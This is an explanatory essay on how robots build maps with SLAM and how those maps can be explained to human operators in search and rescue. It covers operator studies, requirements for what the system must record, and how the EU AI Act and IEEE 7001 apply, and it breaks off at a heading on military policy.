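# Explaining Robot-Built Maps to Human Operators

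## Background: how robots build maps and what it means to explain one

Robots that explore a damaged building, a nuclear site or a stretch of city build a map of the place as they move through it. The operator, who supervises one or more of these robots, is usually somewhere else and knows the place mainly through the map. Explaining the map means answering the operator's questions about it, such as why it shows a wall in a particular spot, how a shape got the label "door", or whether any sensor has covered the space behind it.

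A supervisor is outside a partly collapsed building that a tracked robot has been exploring for 15 minutes. Her screen shows a floor plan with a corridor running north, two rooms off it and a marker labelled "person" at the far end. The corridor is white, meaning open floor, and a stairwell on the other side is grey because the robot has not visited it. She has one rescuer to send and must choose a route. If the map is right, the corridor is the obvious choice. But the screen does not show whether the robot's laser swept that floor five times or only once at the edge of its range, whether the "person" is really a coat, or whether the corridor is some metres from where the plan places it.

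### From measurements to a map

A robot infers its map from measurements of its own motion, taken from its wheels or an inertial sensor, and of its surroundings, taken with cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that returns distances) or radar. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the last three. Cameras are cheap and record appearance in detail, but they do badly in poor light and in front of blank walls. Lidar gives precise geometry but costs more. Radar works in dust and fog, but its returns are coarse and noisy. A single camera also cannot determine scale without other information, because a corridor and a copy twice its size can produce the same images. In a dark, dusty building, the choice of sensor therefore affects which parts of the map deserve doubt.

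The robot needs to know its own position to map what it measures, but it needs a map to find its position, and it starts with neither. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) estimates both together from the same stream of noisy readings. According to *SLAM Handbook*, by Carlone, Kim and colleagues, the problem took shape in the late 1980s, and Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard coined the name in 1995.

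SLAM software usually has two stages. The front end turns raw data into constraints, such as "the robot moved 1.2 metres between these two scans" or "this corner is the corner from two seconds ago". The back end searches for the path and map that best fit all the constraints. The operator sees the back end's output, but many errors start in the front end. Gammelli and colleagues identify data association, the matching of a new reading to something already in the map, as the most fragile component in many systems. One wrong match adds a large false constraint, and the back end may distort the rest of the path and map to fit it.

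The output can take several forms. One is an occupancy map, a grid in which each cell holds the estimated probability that something solid is there. Cells with values near one appear as walls, those with values near zero as free floor, and those without useful readings as unknown. Small cells take more memory and computing time, while large ones blur detail and can misrepresent narrow passages, such as a gap beside a fallen beam that a rescuer might need to use.

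A pose graph, by contrast, stores the robot's successive poses (each a position plus a heading) and the measured displacements between them. Gammelli and colleagues reserve the name for graphs of poses alone and call graphs that also contain landmarks factor graphs. Colelough (2024), in *Advancing Frontiers in SLAM*, a survey of mapping with named categories, uses "pose graph" for graphs of landmarks too. That looser sense is convenient for discussing what operators see. A system can keep both a pose graph, to work out where the robot was, and an occupancy map, drawn from the scans it took along the way.

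The back end's method affects how well a map can be explained as well as how accurate it is. Some back ends are filters, which maintain an estimate of the current position and the map and merge each reading into it. Others store the whole path and all its constraints as a graph and solve for everything again when new data arrive. If the system keeps the graph, a program can trace a wall on the map back to the scans that produced it. A filter loses that link unless an engineer has set up a separate log.

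Each measured displacement carries a small error, and these errors add up to what is called drift. After a long corridor, drift can leave the robot's estimated position well away from the true one and distort the map. Loop closure is the main remedy. The software stores a compact description of each place, searches for one that resembles the current view, and checks the geometry of the candidates. If one passes, the front end links the present pose to the old one, and the back end spreads the accumulated error along the whole path so that the ends meet. A corridor the supervisor has been studying may then suddenly shift or turn on her screen, although no robot has gone back to it.

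A false loop closure can distort the map severely, for example by merging two similar corridors in different wings. Designers therefore tend to make the test strict and accept that it will miss some true closures, as Gammelli and colleagues report. Missed closures can also cause problems for an operator, because the same room may appear on the map twice.

Two further assumptions are easy to overlook on a finished floor plan. A pose graph holds only relative displacements, so the entire map could slide or rotate without contradicting any measurement. The software therefore fixes one pose, usually the first, at a chosen origin. The map can show that the supervisor's corridor runs north only if someone has aligned that origin with a compass or a building plan. The standard derivations also assume that the world is static during the mission, which is doubtful in a building that is still settling.

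### Labels and the methods behind them

A semantic label attaches a human-readable category, such as "door", to part of this geometry. Usually, a neural network trained on example pictures finds a door in the camera image, and the software uses the robot's estimated pose to project that part of the image onto the map. A label can therefore be wrong because the network misidentified the object or because the software put the label in the wrong place. A label may also not match the geometry around it because the two update at different rates. In the textbook's example of a small drone, the object detector handles about 30 frames a second, while the 3D map updates about twice a second. Labels can be attached to grid cells, landmarks or the objects in a scene graph, which is a map stored as objects and rooms with named relations between them.

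Colelough divides the methods for this work into symbolic and sub-symbolic. A sub-symbolic method learns from data a function that turns inputs into outputs. The door-finding network is sub-symbolic and computes with a great many numerical weights, none of which has a name. A symbolic method reasons with named categories and explicit rules. Suppose an ontology, a formal list of categories with their properties and relations, lists "person" among the things that move and "wall" among the things that stay. Suppose also that a rule keeps moving things out of the permanent map. If the supervisor asks why the corridor is empty on the map when the video showed a man in it, the program can display the rule.

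Working systems combine the two. Colelough describes a family of such systems for places where people are present. A network finds the objects in each image, a simple check on their categories decides which ones can move, and the software removes those before passing the image to the mapping program. This is sensible in an office, but in search and rescue it would remove the people the supervisor is looking for, unless the system recorded them elsewhere. An operator who did not know about the filter would see an empty corridor on the map and wrongly conclude that the robot had found no one there.

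Colelough argues that sub-symbolic methods lack a clearly explainable process, and concludes that trust in a map requires some symbolic reasoning. This seems too strong, because a rule that takes its facts from a neural network can explain only what happens after the network assigns a label. If the network has mistaken a coat for a person, the explanation will be clear but wrong. The geometric part of SLAM also doesn't fit well into the division between symbolic and sub-symbolic methods. An occupancy map consists only of numbers, but each number has a fixed meaning and an engineer can write out the formula that produced it. Symbolic methods do offer a vocabulary that the operator and program share, and Colelough's own SymboSLAM, which judges what kind of area the robots have found, depends on it.

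### What the operator has to be aware of

The usual measure of an operator's understanding of events is situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described in 1995 at three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. In perception, the supervisor notices the white corridor, the marker at its end and the grey stairwell. In comprehension, she understands that the corridor is the only known way to the marker and that grey means "not visited" rather than "blocked". In projection, she estimates what comes next, such as how long the rescuer will need and whether the route is likely to stay open that long.

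She could do all three perfectly and still be wrong about the building, because she perceives the map rather than the building itself. She also needs some awareness of the machine. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory addressed this with the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts the information a machine should provide into three matching levels.

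- **Level 1: what the agent is doing and trying to do.** The display shows that the robot is mapping the north corridor, which rooms it has covered and where it currently places itself.
- **Level 2: why.** The display shows that the end wall rests on three lidar scans, that the software joined two stretches of corridor after a loop closure at a doorway, and that the robot skipped the stairwell because it cannot climb the rubble there.
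- **Level 3: what the agent expects, and how sure it is.** The display shows which area the robot should cover next, how far its position may be off and how likely the corridor is to be passable.

The model fits maps imperfectly because it was designed for agents that act. A map has no goals, and the "reasoning" for drawing a wall is an inference from sensor readings, whereas the model mostly covers choices between courses of action. The order of the questions still works well enough for maps.

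*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which describes software models from a drone project called Drone Response, splits transparency into observability and predictability and ties both to Endsley's account. In the paper, predictability includes how the machine's reliability changes and under what circumstances. For a map, that might mean knowing that position estimates get worse in long, featureless corridors, which a supervisor could use before an error appears.

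### Transparency, explanation and the words around them

In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) study teams of people and swarms, which are groups of robots that coordinate among themselves. They argue that "transparency" is a popular word with no agreed definition, and that people sometimes use it interchangeably with related terms. They make transparency the overarching concept and place interpretability, explainability and predictability under it. In their account, transparency contributes to situation awareness, which helps create teams that people can justifiably trust.

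Roughly speaking, the supervisor's map is interpretable under this scheme if she can make sense of what it shows, explainable if she can get a reason for an entry, and predictable if she can anticipate how it will change, for example when the robot turns back and closes a loop. A map can have some of these properties and lack others. A clean floor plan, for instance, is very easy to read but may include no reasons for its entries.

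Explainability is harder with many robots. In Colelough's summary of the architecture, each robot gathers its own experience, their knowledge diverges, and no single account emerges. The architecture's answer is to give the duty of explaining to a few control agents. That spares the operator from questioning twenty machines, though a control agent can pass on only what the other robots have reported to it. (One sentence of the summary has "interoperability" where the architecture has "interpretability". It looks like a slip, since the survey has the right word elsewhere.)

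Other authors define these terms differently. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, defines transparency as the availability of information to an observer and interpretability as how far the observer can understand that information, while explainability concerns reasons. It treats the three as parallel concepts, with explaining as one way to achieve transparency and interpretability. Colelough, quoting Australian defence researchers, instead defines transparency as the operator's *awareness* of what an autonomous agent does, decides and intends.

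A robot could publish every scan and constraint in a log of several gigabytes. It would be highly transparent by Woodgate and colleagues' definition to anyone who can open the log, but hardly transparent by the awareness definition to a supervisor with two minutes to choose a route. The log could satisfy a specification that asks for "a transparent map" without choosing between these definitions. The awareness definition is safer for people who must act on a map. It defines transparency as how far the operator can know what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

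Woodgate and colleagues treat an explanation as communication between an explainer and a recipient that answers a how, what, where or why question. They distinguish giving reasons from the effect those reasons have on the listener. For a map, an explanation answers an operator's question about why the map shows what it shows. Finding out whether the answer helped the operator is a separate, later step.

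*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with human-swarm teams in crisis management, adds two conditions. Explanations should be selective, timely and suited to the recipient's role, because unfiltered information can overwhelm people. Someone should also be able to act on them, or they achieve little. A dashboard of confidence scores may meet a formal requirement but still leave operators unable to verify, contest or correct a classification. For example, a supervisor who reads "person, 62%" but cannot call up the picture behind it cannot check whether the label is right.

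### Content, process and action

An operator of a mapping robot can ask about the map's content ("What is this grey patch?"), the process that made the map ("Which robot put a wall here, from what reading, and when?"), or an action based on the map ("Why did the robot turn back at the doorway?"). Explaining a map covers content and process. Questions about action belong mostly to research on explainable planning, which has to account for goals, costs and rejected alternatives.

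Explaining what a map shows is not entirely separate from explaining what the robot did. The stairwell is grey because the robot did not go there, so an honest answer about the map's content has to mention the robot's actions. The map also influences what people do. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter on military robots, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) consider a system that only merges sensor data into a common picture for commanders. It recommends nothing but can still affect what they decide, though the chapter concedes that the same could be said of any information a person takes in. A robot-built map differs from a scout's verbal report because the supervisor can question the scout, but can query the map only in ways its designers have provided for.

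## Finding out what operators need explained

Before the robot is deployed, designers have to choose which questions operators will be able to answer from its map. They can derive these questions from the decisions operators will face, or ask people who do the job. It is best to do both, because designers working alone miss things that practitioners know, and the published studies of practitioners are small.

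### Starting from the decisions

For the desk half of the work, human-factors specialists use goal-directed task analysis. The analyst writes down the operator's goal, divides it into subgoals, lists the decisions each subgoal involves, and lists what the operator must know to make each decision, sorted by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a search by 20 simulated robots. The robots looked for the source of a signal, as they might look for a chemical or radioactive hazard, while a person with a tablet marked dangerous cells for them to avoid. The analysis produced six groups of information: the positions of the target and the working robots, the robots' movements, the progress of time, the state of moving obstacles, robot losses, and trapped robots. The study used the results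 to design the tablet's screen and to write the questions that tested participants' awareness.

The same steps work for the supervisor outside the collapsed building. Her goal is to bring out the person at the end of the corridor without losing the rescuer. One of her decisions is whether to send the rescuer now or have the robot scan again first. To decide, she must know where the map shows open floor (perception), whether five laser sweeps support it or only one (comprehension), and whether the floor will probably stay passable until the rescuer is back (projection). A designer who listed only features of the building would have missed the second item, which concerns the evidence for the map.

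The method depends on the analyst knowing which decisions come up. An engineer who has never worked at a disaster site might not think of an ambulance stuck behind an abandoned car, which first responders mentioned when researchers asked them.

### What responders want a map to show

*First Responders’ Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 first responders from eight countries, including firefighters, emergency medical staff and on-site commanders. In the questionnaire, "semantic information" includes object labels, how objects affect each other, what risks they pose and what help is nearby.

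The researchers asked respondents for the three most important kinds of semantic information and pooled the answers without ranking them, so the results don't show whether hazards, for example, matter more than routes. The pooled list includes the type and extent of the event, where people and animals are, objects and hazards, distances to them, available paths, and resources such as a nearby medical centre. One respondent stressed the distance to dangerous objects such as a gas tank. The labels "ambulance" and "car" would not be enough to convey the entry about the blocked ambulance. The map would also have to store the relation "blocks", as a scene graph can.

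Respondents rated semantic information as moderately useful. On a five-point scale, they gave it a mean of 3.6 for building situation awareness and 3.9 for helping to predict or mitigate emergencies that nobody had foreseen before the mission.

Ratings differed little between operators, supervisors, commanders and specialists, but differed more with experience, with people who had over ten years in the field giving higher scores. Junior and senior responders both focused on risk. Junior responders, who mostly work on the front line, also focused on objects, positions and distances, while senior ones, who often lead teams, also focused on context such as medical centres. Going by the survey's percentages, about six respondents were junior and seven senior, and the researchers did not try to separate experience from role or education. A designer could reasonably infer that a commander and a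 rescuer may need different views of the same map, then check this with the actual users.

The accuracy thresholds are the figures most likely to end up in a specification. On average, respondents wanted labels to be 74.6% accurate before they would trust them and 67.8% accurate before they would find them useful. Most people set the trust threshold equal to or higher than the usefulness threshold, which makes sense if a responder can still use a doubtful label to decide where to look. A few set the usefulness threshold higher. Two of the 22 respondents gave no figure. One would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the information was, and the other thought the requirement depended on the occasion.

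Copying 75% into a contract would be a mistake, because the numbers are questionnaire answers and nobody watched the responders use a map. A responder who wrote 75% might ignore a much better detector after one false alarm, or follow a worse one when no other information was available. The researchers also found that most of the sample had positive general attitudes toward robots, and acknowledged that such people might give robots the benefit of the doubt.

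"Accuracy" is also too vague to specify a detector. Suppose a building has 100 rooms and two of them contain a person. A detector that never reports anybody is right about 98 rooms, so it is 98% accurate but useless. A specification needs separate limits for missed people and false alarms, because a missed person can die, while a false alarm usually just causes a detour.

Mine rescuers can differ widely in what they say they would accept from a robot. *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (2026) reports interviews with ten rescue personnel and specialists, seven of whom had worked in a real mine emergency. One would not accept electronics that failed even one per cent of the time. Another wanted to see trials first and check that the robot had been accurate. A third would accept data from a robot but not decisions. They had reason to be cautious, since rescue robots had broken down or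 proved unusable at several mine disasters.

The miners were also much more specific about content than the survey respondents. They wanted the map to show roof falls, water, refuge chambers, whether each ventilation door was open or closed, and whether the stoppings (walls that steer the air) were intact. Nearly all put gas readings first, and one said that without air-quality numbers the rest was irrelevant. For these users, a good explanation of the mapped walls would not make up for missing gas readings.

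They also wanted to correct the map, for example by adding a roof fall that a team had found but the robot had missed, and to compare the robot's map with the existing mine map. The researchers therefore recommend a change history and an undo function, and warn against automatic updates that no user has reviewed. Since a map entry may come from a person or a robot, the record of its origin has to allow for both.

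### What changes when several robots share the work

An operator looking at a single robot's map may need to know what the robot saw. With many robots, the operator may also need to know how many of them saw it and whether they agree. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 experts in swarm robotics about an imagined rescue after a hurricane hits a settlement and traps people under debris. A swarm of drones must find the survivors, judge their condition and advise where to send ground rescue vehicles. The experts considered two failures, one in which the swarm suddenly stops on its way to the search area and another in which it searches the area but misses some of the casualties.

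The experts wrote down how they would explain each failure and the questions they would ask to diagnose it. The researchers sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each came up. The last column below lists a corresponding question about a map for each category.

| Category | Explanations | Questions | The matching question about a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | How many robots saw this object, and did any of them disagree? |
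| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Is this route clear, and where is the robot now? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | Has every robot's latest data reached this map? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | Could this sensor have detected a person here? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Did any robot have the job of searching this room? |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | Did the detector's training include places like this one? |

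Of the 57 questions, 18 were about consensus among the robots. One expert asked how many robots had detected the casualties, and another asked which features of a casualty the robots had agreed on. A merged map usually discards this information when it shows a single marker for a person, and whether it can be recovered depends on how the software combines the robots' maps.

The missed casualty is the more useful of the two cases for mapping, because the map shows nothing at the place where something is wrong. The experts' explanations included a casualty beyond the sensors' range, too few robots assigned to the area, a poor connection and a casualty who had since moved. The supervisor would see an empty floor in every case. She can tell these causes apart only if the system has recorded where each robot went and what its sensors covered.

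These people were experts, however, not operators. Twelve of the 26 were researchers, six were doctoral students, two were lecturers and six had industrial roles. The questionnaire asked them to debug a failure, so naturally someone wanted to know the swarm's "response threshold function". The supervisor with one rescuer to send would not ask about that. The counts also depend on the two failures chosen for the study. If the imagined swarm had reported a casualty who wasn't there, the order of the categories might have been different. The researchers who ran the study call for follow-up work with other people involved in swarm systems.

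Later interviews partly meet that call. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked with robots, some of them in search and rescue, nuclear-accident exercises or mine inspection. Participants who worked with several robots, or planned to, said that more robots per person meant more to keep track of. Some added that a person in charge of many robots needs a high-level picture instead of details on each one. This suggests showing one marker first and the individual sightings only on request. But 14 of the 16 worked in robotics research or engineering, so the group is closer to the swarm experts than to a fire crew. The mine-rescue interviews are better evidence about real users, although they covered a single robot and did not test a map.

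### How operators phrase their questions

Questions have been sorted by form more thoroughly in research on robot planning than in research on maps. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, studied programs that find collision-free routes for many robots at once. They interviewed four experts who worked on warehouses, mines, construction and computer games, then sent a questionnaire to ten more. From this they catalogued "why" questions and the kinds of answers they might receive. The questions are about routes, but several of the forms also suit maps.

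Many questions contrast what happened with what the person expected, such as why the robot took one path instead of another. An operator might ask why the map shows a wall where the building plan has a door. If the system knows the expected alternative, it can give a shorter answer, because it need only show the evidence that distinguishes a wall from a door.

Another kind of question is about patterns, such as why there is always congestion in the same area. For maps, the equivalent would be "Why does the map always go wrong in this corridor?" An engineer is more likely to ask this than a supervisor in the middle of a rescue, and answering it requires records from several missions.

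Participants also asked what to change to get a different result. Brandao and colleagues built three simple programs that answer such questions. To explain why a robot took path Y instead of path Z, the first program forces the robot onto Z, solves the problem again and compares the costs. The second searches for the lowest priority at which the robot would have taken Z. The third searches for a change to the map, such as an extra obstacle, that would have made Z the best path.

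The same approach can work on the evidence for a map. Suppose the "person" marker is based on two camera images, and its score would fall below the display threshold without the second one, taken at 14:07. A program can detect this by removing each image in turn and recalculating the score. It can then display a note that the marker depends on the 14:07 image, so the supervisor has something specific to look at.

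The planning experts also observed that bad behaviour often starts with one core event, such as a robot blocking a path, whose effects then spread. They wanted an explanation to point to that event. Loop closure is a close equivalent in mapping. An operator who sees forty walls shift needs to hear about the one match that moved them rather than forty separate corrections.

All of this comes from experts, and some question lists are based on even less evidence. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues built explanations for uncrewed boats around three questions: why did you do that, why replan now, and what if? They worked out these questions with one expert from the company that made the boats' software. Consulting one expert is a sensible way to start a prototype, but it cannot show what operators in general want to ask.

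The largest collection of questions comes from ordinary people thinking about household robots. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing chores and collected 1,893 questions. The instructions asked for questions that would make the robot explain its behaviour, yet only 9.8% were "why" questions. The largest category, at 21.4%, was about details of what the robot had done. Another 8.1% were about the state of the surroundings and 6.4% about how the robot knew something. When participants rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer, "why" questions had the second-lowest average. Questions about possible problems, such as what the robot would do if something went wrong or how it made sure its work was correct, had the highest.

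The result comes from a kitchen setting with participants under no pressure, so it may not fully apply to a collapsed building. It still suggests that explanation involves more than answering "why" questions. People who described themselves as novices asked more about facts and the surroundings, while experienced users asked more about difficult situations and how the robot decides. Volunteer rescuers and robot technicians may differ in the same way.

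### When the questions come up

All 16 participants in Senaratne and colleagues' study agreed that how much an operator needs to know changes during a mission. Several said the need was greatest at the beginning, before operators understood the situation. It also rose in unfamiliar or hazardous places and when the robot's software made mistakes, including position errors caused by SLAM. The researchers warn about too much awareness as well as too little, because unneeded information takes up attention and tires people. Participants suggested that future systems let operators ask about a robot's status in ordinary language without looking away from the task, and request explanations of its actions.

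For maps, this favours showing explanations only when the operator asks, except when an event is urgent. The mine rescuers proposed something similar. One wanted an update every 10 to 15 minutes, to leave time to think and plan, while others preferred one every five minutes or every 1,000 feet the robot travelled. But one rescuer wanted the robot to return immediately if it found a person, a fire or explosives.

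When a robot's map is updated only at intervals, the operator is often looking at an old version. Human mapping has the same problem. For *CoMap*, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues interviewed nine search-and-rescue professionals. One described how field teams mark up paper maps, photograph them and send the pictures to a liaison officer. The officer checks and digitises the marks, then merges them into the command map, which needs updating every ten minutes. The commander and the field team can therefore be working from different versions.

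One of Naiseh and colleagues' experts suggested hiding an explanation when it no longer matches the swarm's current state. For a map, showing how old the explanation is seems better. If the software hid the evidence for a marker, the supervisor could not tell whether the marker came from an old sighting or never had any support. The mine-rescue researchers recommend displaying the time since the last update and the time until the next one, which lets her judge whether to wait.

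### From questions to requirements

A question becomes a requirement when someone specifies who needs the answer, when they need it, and what data the system must have to give it. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes examples of suitable wording. One requires robotic systems to "record and make available operational and performance data" to the crew and support staff. Another requires the system's state, a projection of its future state (such as whether the battery will last for the planned distance), and the uncertainty in that projection. Answering operators' questions already requires many records, and legal duties may add more.

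The data matter most, because a designer can improve a screen later but cannot recover a scan the robot has deleted. Missing records are a particular danger when a language model answers the operator's questions. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that such a model may make up an answer if it has no access to the robot's logs, and a fluent but invented explanation of why the map shows a wall would be worse than none.

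The table below lists seven questions drawn from the evidence. The findings from responders and miners directly support "What is this?" and the need to know how old and how reliable an entry is. The miners' wish to compare and correct maps supports the question about changes, and the swarm experts' missed casualty supports the one about unseen areas. The case for explaining an area's classification is less direct. Senior responders wanted judgements of risk and context, and a commander who acts on such a judgement will sometimes have to defend it. "What would change the answer?" comes mainly from planning experts, so a team with little time should build it last. The users and moments in the table are a starting point for each team to correct, ideally by going through a past mission with the people who worked on it.

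| Operator's question | Who needs the answer | When | What the system must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is this? | The supervisor, and a rescuer about to enter | A new marker appears, or a planned route passes near one | The label and its position, the image or scan behind it, and the next most likely labels |
| How sure is this? | The supervisor | Before she sends a person or relies on a route | Separate confidence values for the label and the position, the number of readings, and the detector's rates of misses and false alarms in similar places |
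| Who saw it, and when? | The supervisor of several robots, and the commander | Reports conflict, or an entry may be out of date | The robot or person, sensor, position and time for every reading, and the time it reached the map |
| Why is this area classed so? | The commander | Before dividing the site into zones or assigning teams | The objects, measurements and rules behind the class, and the classes that came close |
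| What has not been seen? | The supervisor and the commander | Before anyone declares an area clear, and when choosing where to search next | Which sensors covered each part of the map, from what distance and how often, and the reason for each gap |
| Why did the map change? | Anyone who planned from an earlier version, above all a team already inside | After a loop closure, a merger of maps or a correction by hand | Dated versions of the map, the event behind each change, and the author of each manual edit |
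| What would change the answer? | The supervisor, and later the engineer | The evidence is close to a threshold and another look is possible | The original readings, the thresholds, and the software version needed to recalculate without a reading or with a new one |

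## What laws, standards and military policy require

None of the main laws, standards and military policies on transparent AI was written specifically for robot-built maps. They apply to mapping robots through broader categories, such as emergency dispatch, machinery or weapons. A buyer who wants answers to the operator questions in the table above will therefore usually have to require them in the contract. The laws, standards and policies still help, because they determine what the maker must document and contain wording the buyer can reuse in the contract.

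### Whom the EU's AI Act binds

The AI Act mainly binds two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the running example, the robot's maker is the provider and the fire service is the deployer, though a fire service that built its own mapping software would be both. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, use "operator" for any organisation in the chain, from manufacturer to deployer. The supervisor at the screen is a person to whom the deployer assigns oversight, not an operator in that sense.

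Software counts as an AI system only if it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A neural network that labels doors clearly does this. A solver that uses a fixed formula to fit a path to measured displacements may not, but a product that combines it with such a network still contains an AI system.

The Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers a fire service's use of a robot but not an army's use of the same model. The Act also does not apply to testing before a product goes on sale, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A trial at an actual collapse site may therefore bring legal duties that a laboratory trial does not.

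### Whether a search or inspection robot is high-risk

Article 13, on information for deployers, and Article 14, on human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Either its use is listed in Annex III, or it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party conformity assessment.

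For search robots, the relevant entry in Annex III covers systems intended to dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities among them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that these services may include search and rescue organisations. The guidelines also describe a system very similar to the supervisor's screen, which combines data from human responders, rescue robots or drones, and hazard sensors to show an on-site commander where casualties are. The Commission places this system within the entry because of its link to triage, but exempts it because it only arranges existing factual information and does not evaluate it to decide who comes first.

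Under the same guidelines, a system that recommends how to allocate staff against a wildfire is high-risk, even though people still make the decision. On this reading, the supervisor's floor plan with its "person" marker would probably be exempt. If the software ranked several markers by urgency, or advised her to send the rescuer down the corridor, it probably would not be exempt. Colouring casualties by triage class would also make it high-risk. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes a drone protocol that sets priorities from major bleeding, walking, consciousness and signs of life.

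The exemption looks harder to claim for a map than the example suggests. "Person, 62%" is a network's guess about a shape, which is hard to call existing factual information. Article 6(3) also allows the exemption only if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and people build rescue maps to influence where rescuers go. A maker that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system, and must register the system. The example may also change, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were a draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026, before formal adoption. It would be unwise to leave out logging because of one example in a draft.

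In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery, which includes ground robots, to a part of the AI Act where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For drones, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components.

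The amendment also redefined "safety component". Software qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for user assistance or convenience, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. A map that the robot relies on to avoid driving into people probably qualifies. A map that only appears on the supervisor's screen could also qualify, even though it resembles user assistance, because showing open floor where there is a hole could endanger people or property.

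Inspection robots at a waterworks or power station may fall under a separate entry in Annex III, for safety components of critical infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says the entry applies only if the deployer is an officially designated critical entity and the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The same robot could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another. A map that only helps to schedule routine maintenance would probably fall outside the entry at both.

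The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A model already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling identical units. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A publicly run fire service that buys a high-risk robot in 2026 may still be using it in 2030, and installing a new person detector before then might count as a significant change.

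### What Articles 13 and 14 would demand of a map

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and lists what the instructions must contain. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Article 12 requires automatic logging. The table below lists evidence a maker could offer for a map.

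| Duty | Possible evidence for a map |
|---|---|
| Deployers can interpret the output (Article 13) | A legend that separates open floor, unvisited space and space without usable readings, with results showing that trained supervisors read it correctly |
| Instructions give accuracy and known conditions that create risk (Article 13) | Rates of missed people and false alarms by type of site, and position error in long corridors, dust and darkness |
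| The system logs events, and the instructions explain how to read the logs (Articles 12 and 13) | A walk-through from a marker to the image and scan behind it, completed by someone outside the maker's team |
| The overseer understands the system's limits and can spot anomalies (Article 14) | Alerts when a sensor fails or the position estimate degrades, and training records |
| The overseer stays aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much (Article 14) | Training missions with deliberately wrong labels, and a count of how many the supervisors caught |
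| The overseer can disregard or reverse the output and stop the system (Article 14) | Controls to reject a map entry and halt the robot, with a log of each use |

Article 13 does not clearly oblige a maker to build any means of explaining a system's output, because the instructions must describe such means only "where applicable". The EU postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late, and without those standards makers have no settled test of how much evidence is enough. Until one exists, buyers should give more weight to error rates from realistic sites than to a well-written manual.

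### Grading a robot under IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a voluntary standard that becomes binding only when a maker adopts it or a contract cites it. It covers autonomous systems, including robots, and defines testable levels of transparency from 0 to 5. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, incident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings, because a record that is enough for an investigator may be useless to someone in the middle of a mission. The standard does not set one level for every product, so a specification that requires only "compliance with IEEE 7001" does not establish which levels the product must meet.

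Suppose the supervisor's robot comes with a manual that covers typical missions and a simulator for practice. A button on her screen gives the reason for the robot's last movement, such as "turned back because the rubble was too steep", but it does not work on map entries. The table paraphrases the levels for users.

| Level for users | What the user gets | The imagined robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information on how the system works, with example scenarios | Meets it with the manual |
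| 2 | Interactive material for rehearsing situations | Meets it with the simulator |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | Meets it for movements but not for the map |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what the system would do in a given situation | Does not meet it |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs | Does not meet it |

The robot reaches level 3 for its movements, but its map should be rated only level 2 on the same scale. The standard covers questions about the robot's behaviour, whereas many of the supervisor's questions are about the map's content, such as why the grey patch is grey. A contract that cites level 3 should therefore state that the explanation function must cover map entries as well as movements.

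For investigators, higher levels of the scale require better records, and the most demanding levels cover the system's decisions and the reasons for them. Suppose the robot's recorder stores time-stamped scans, positions, detector scores and chosen destinations, but not why the software accepted one loop closure and rejected another. An investigator could replay the mission and see the corridor jump on the map at 14:12, when the software matched two doorways, but could not learn from the record why it matched them. The robot therefore falls short of the top level. The evidence to ask for is a replay by someone who has only the recorder's files. With several robots, the files must also show which robot supplied each entry.

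### Military policy on transparent systems

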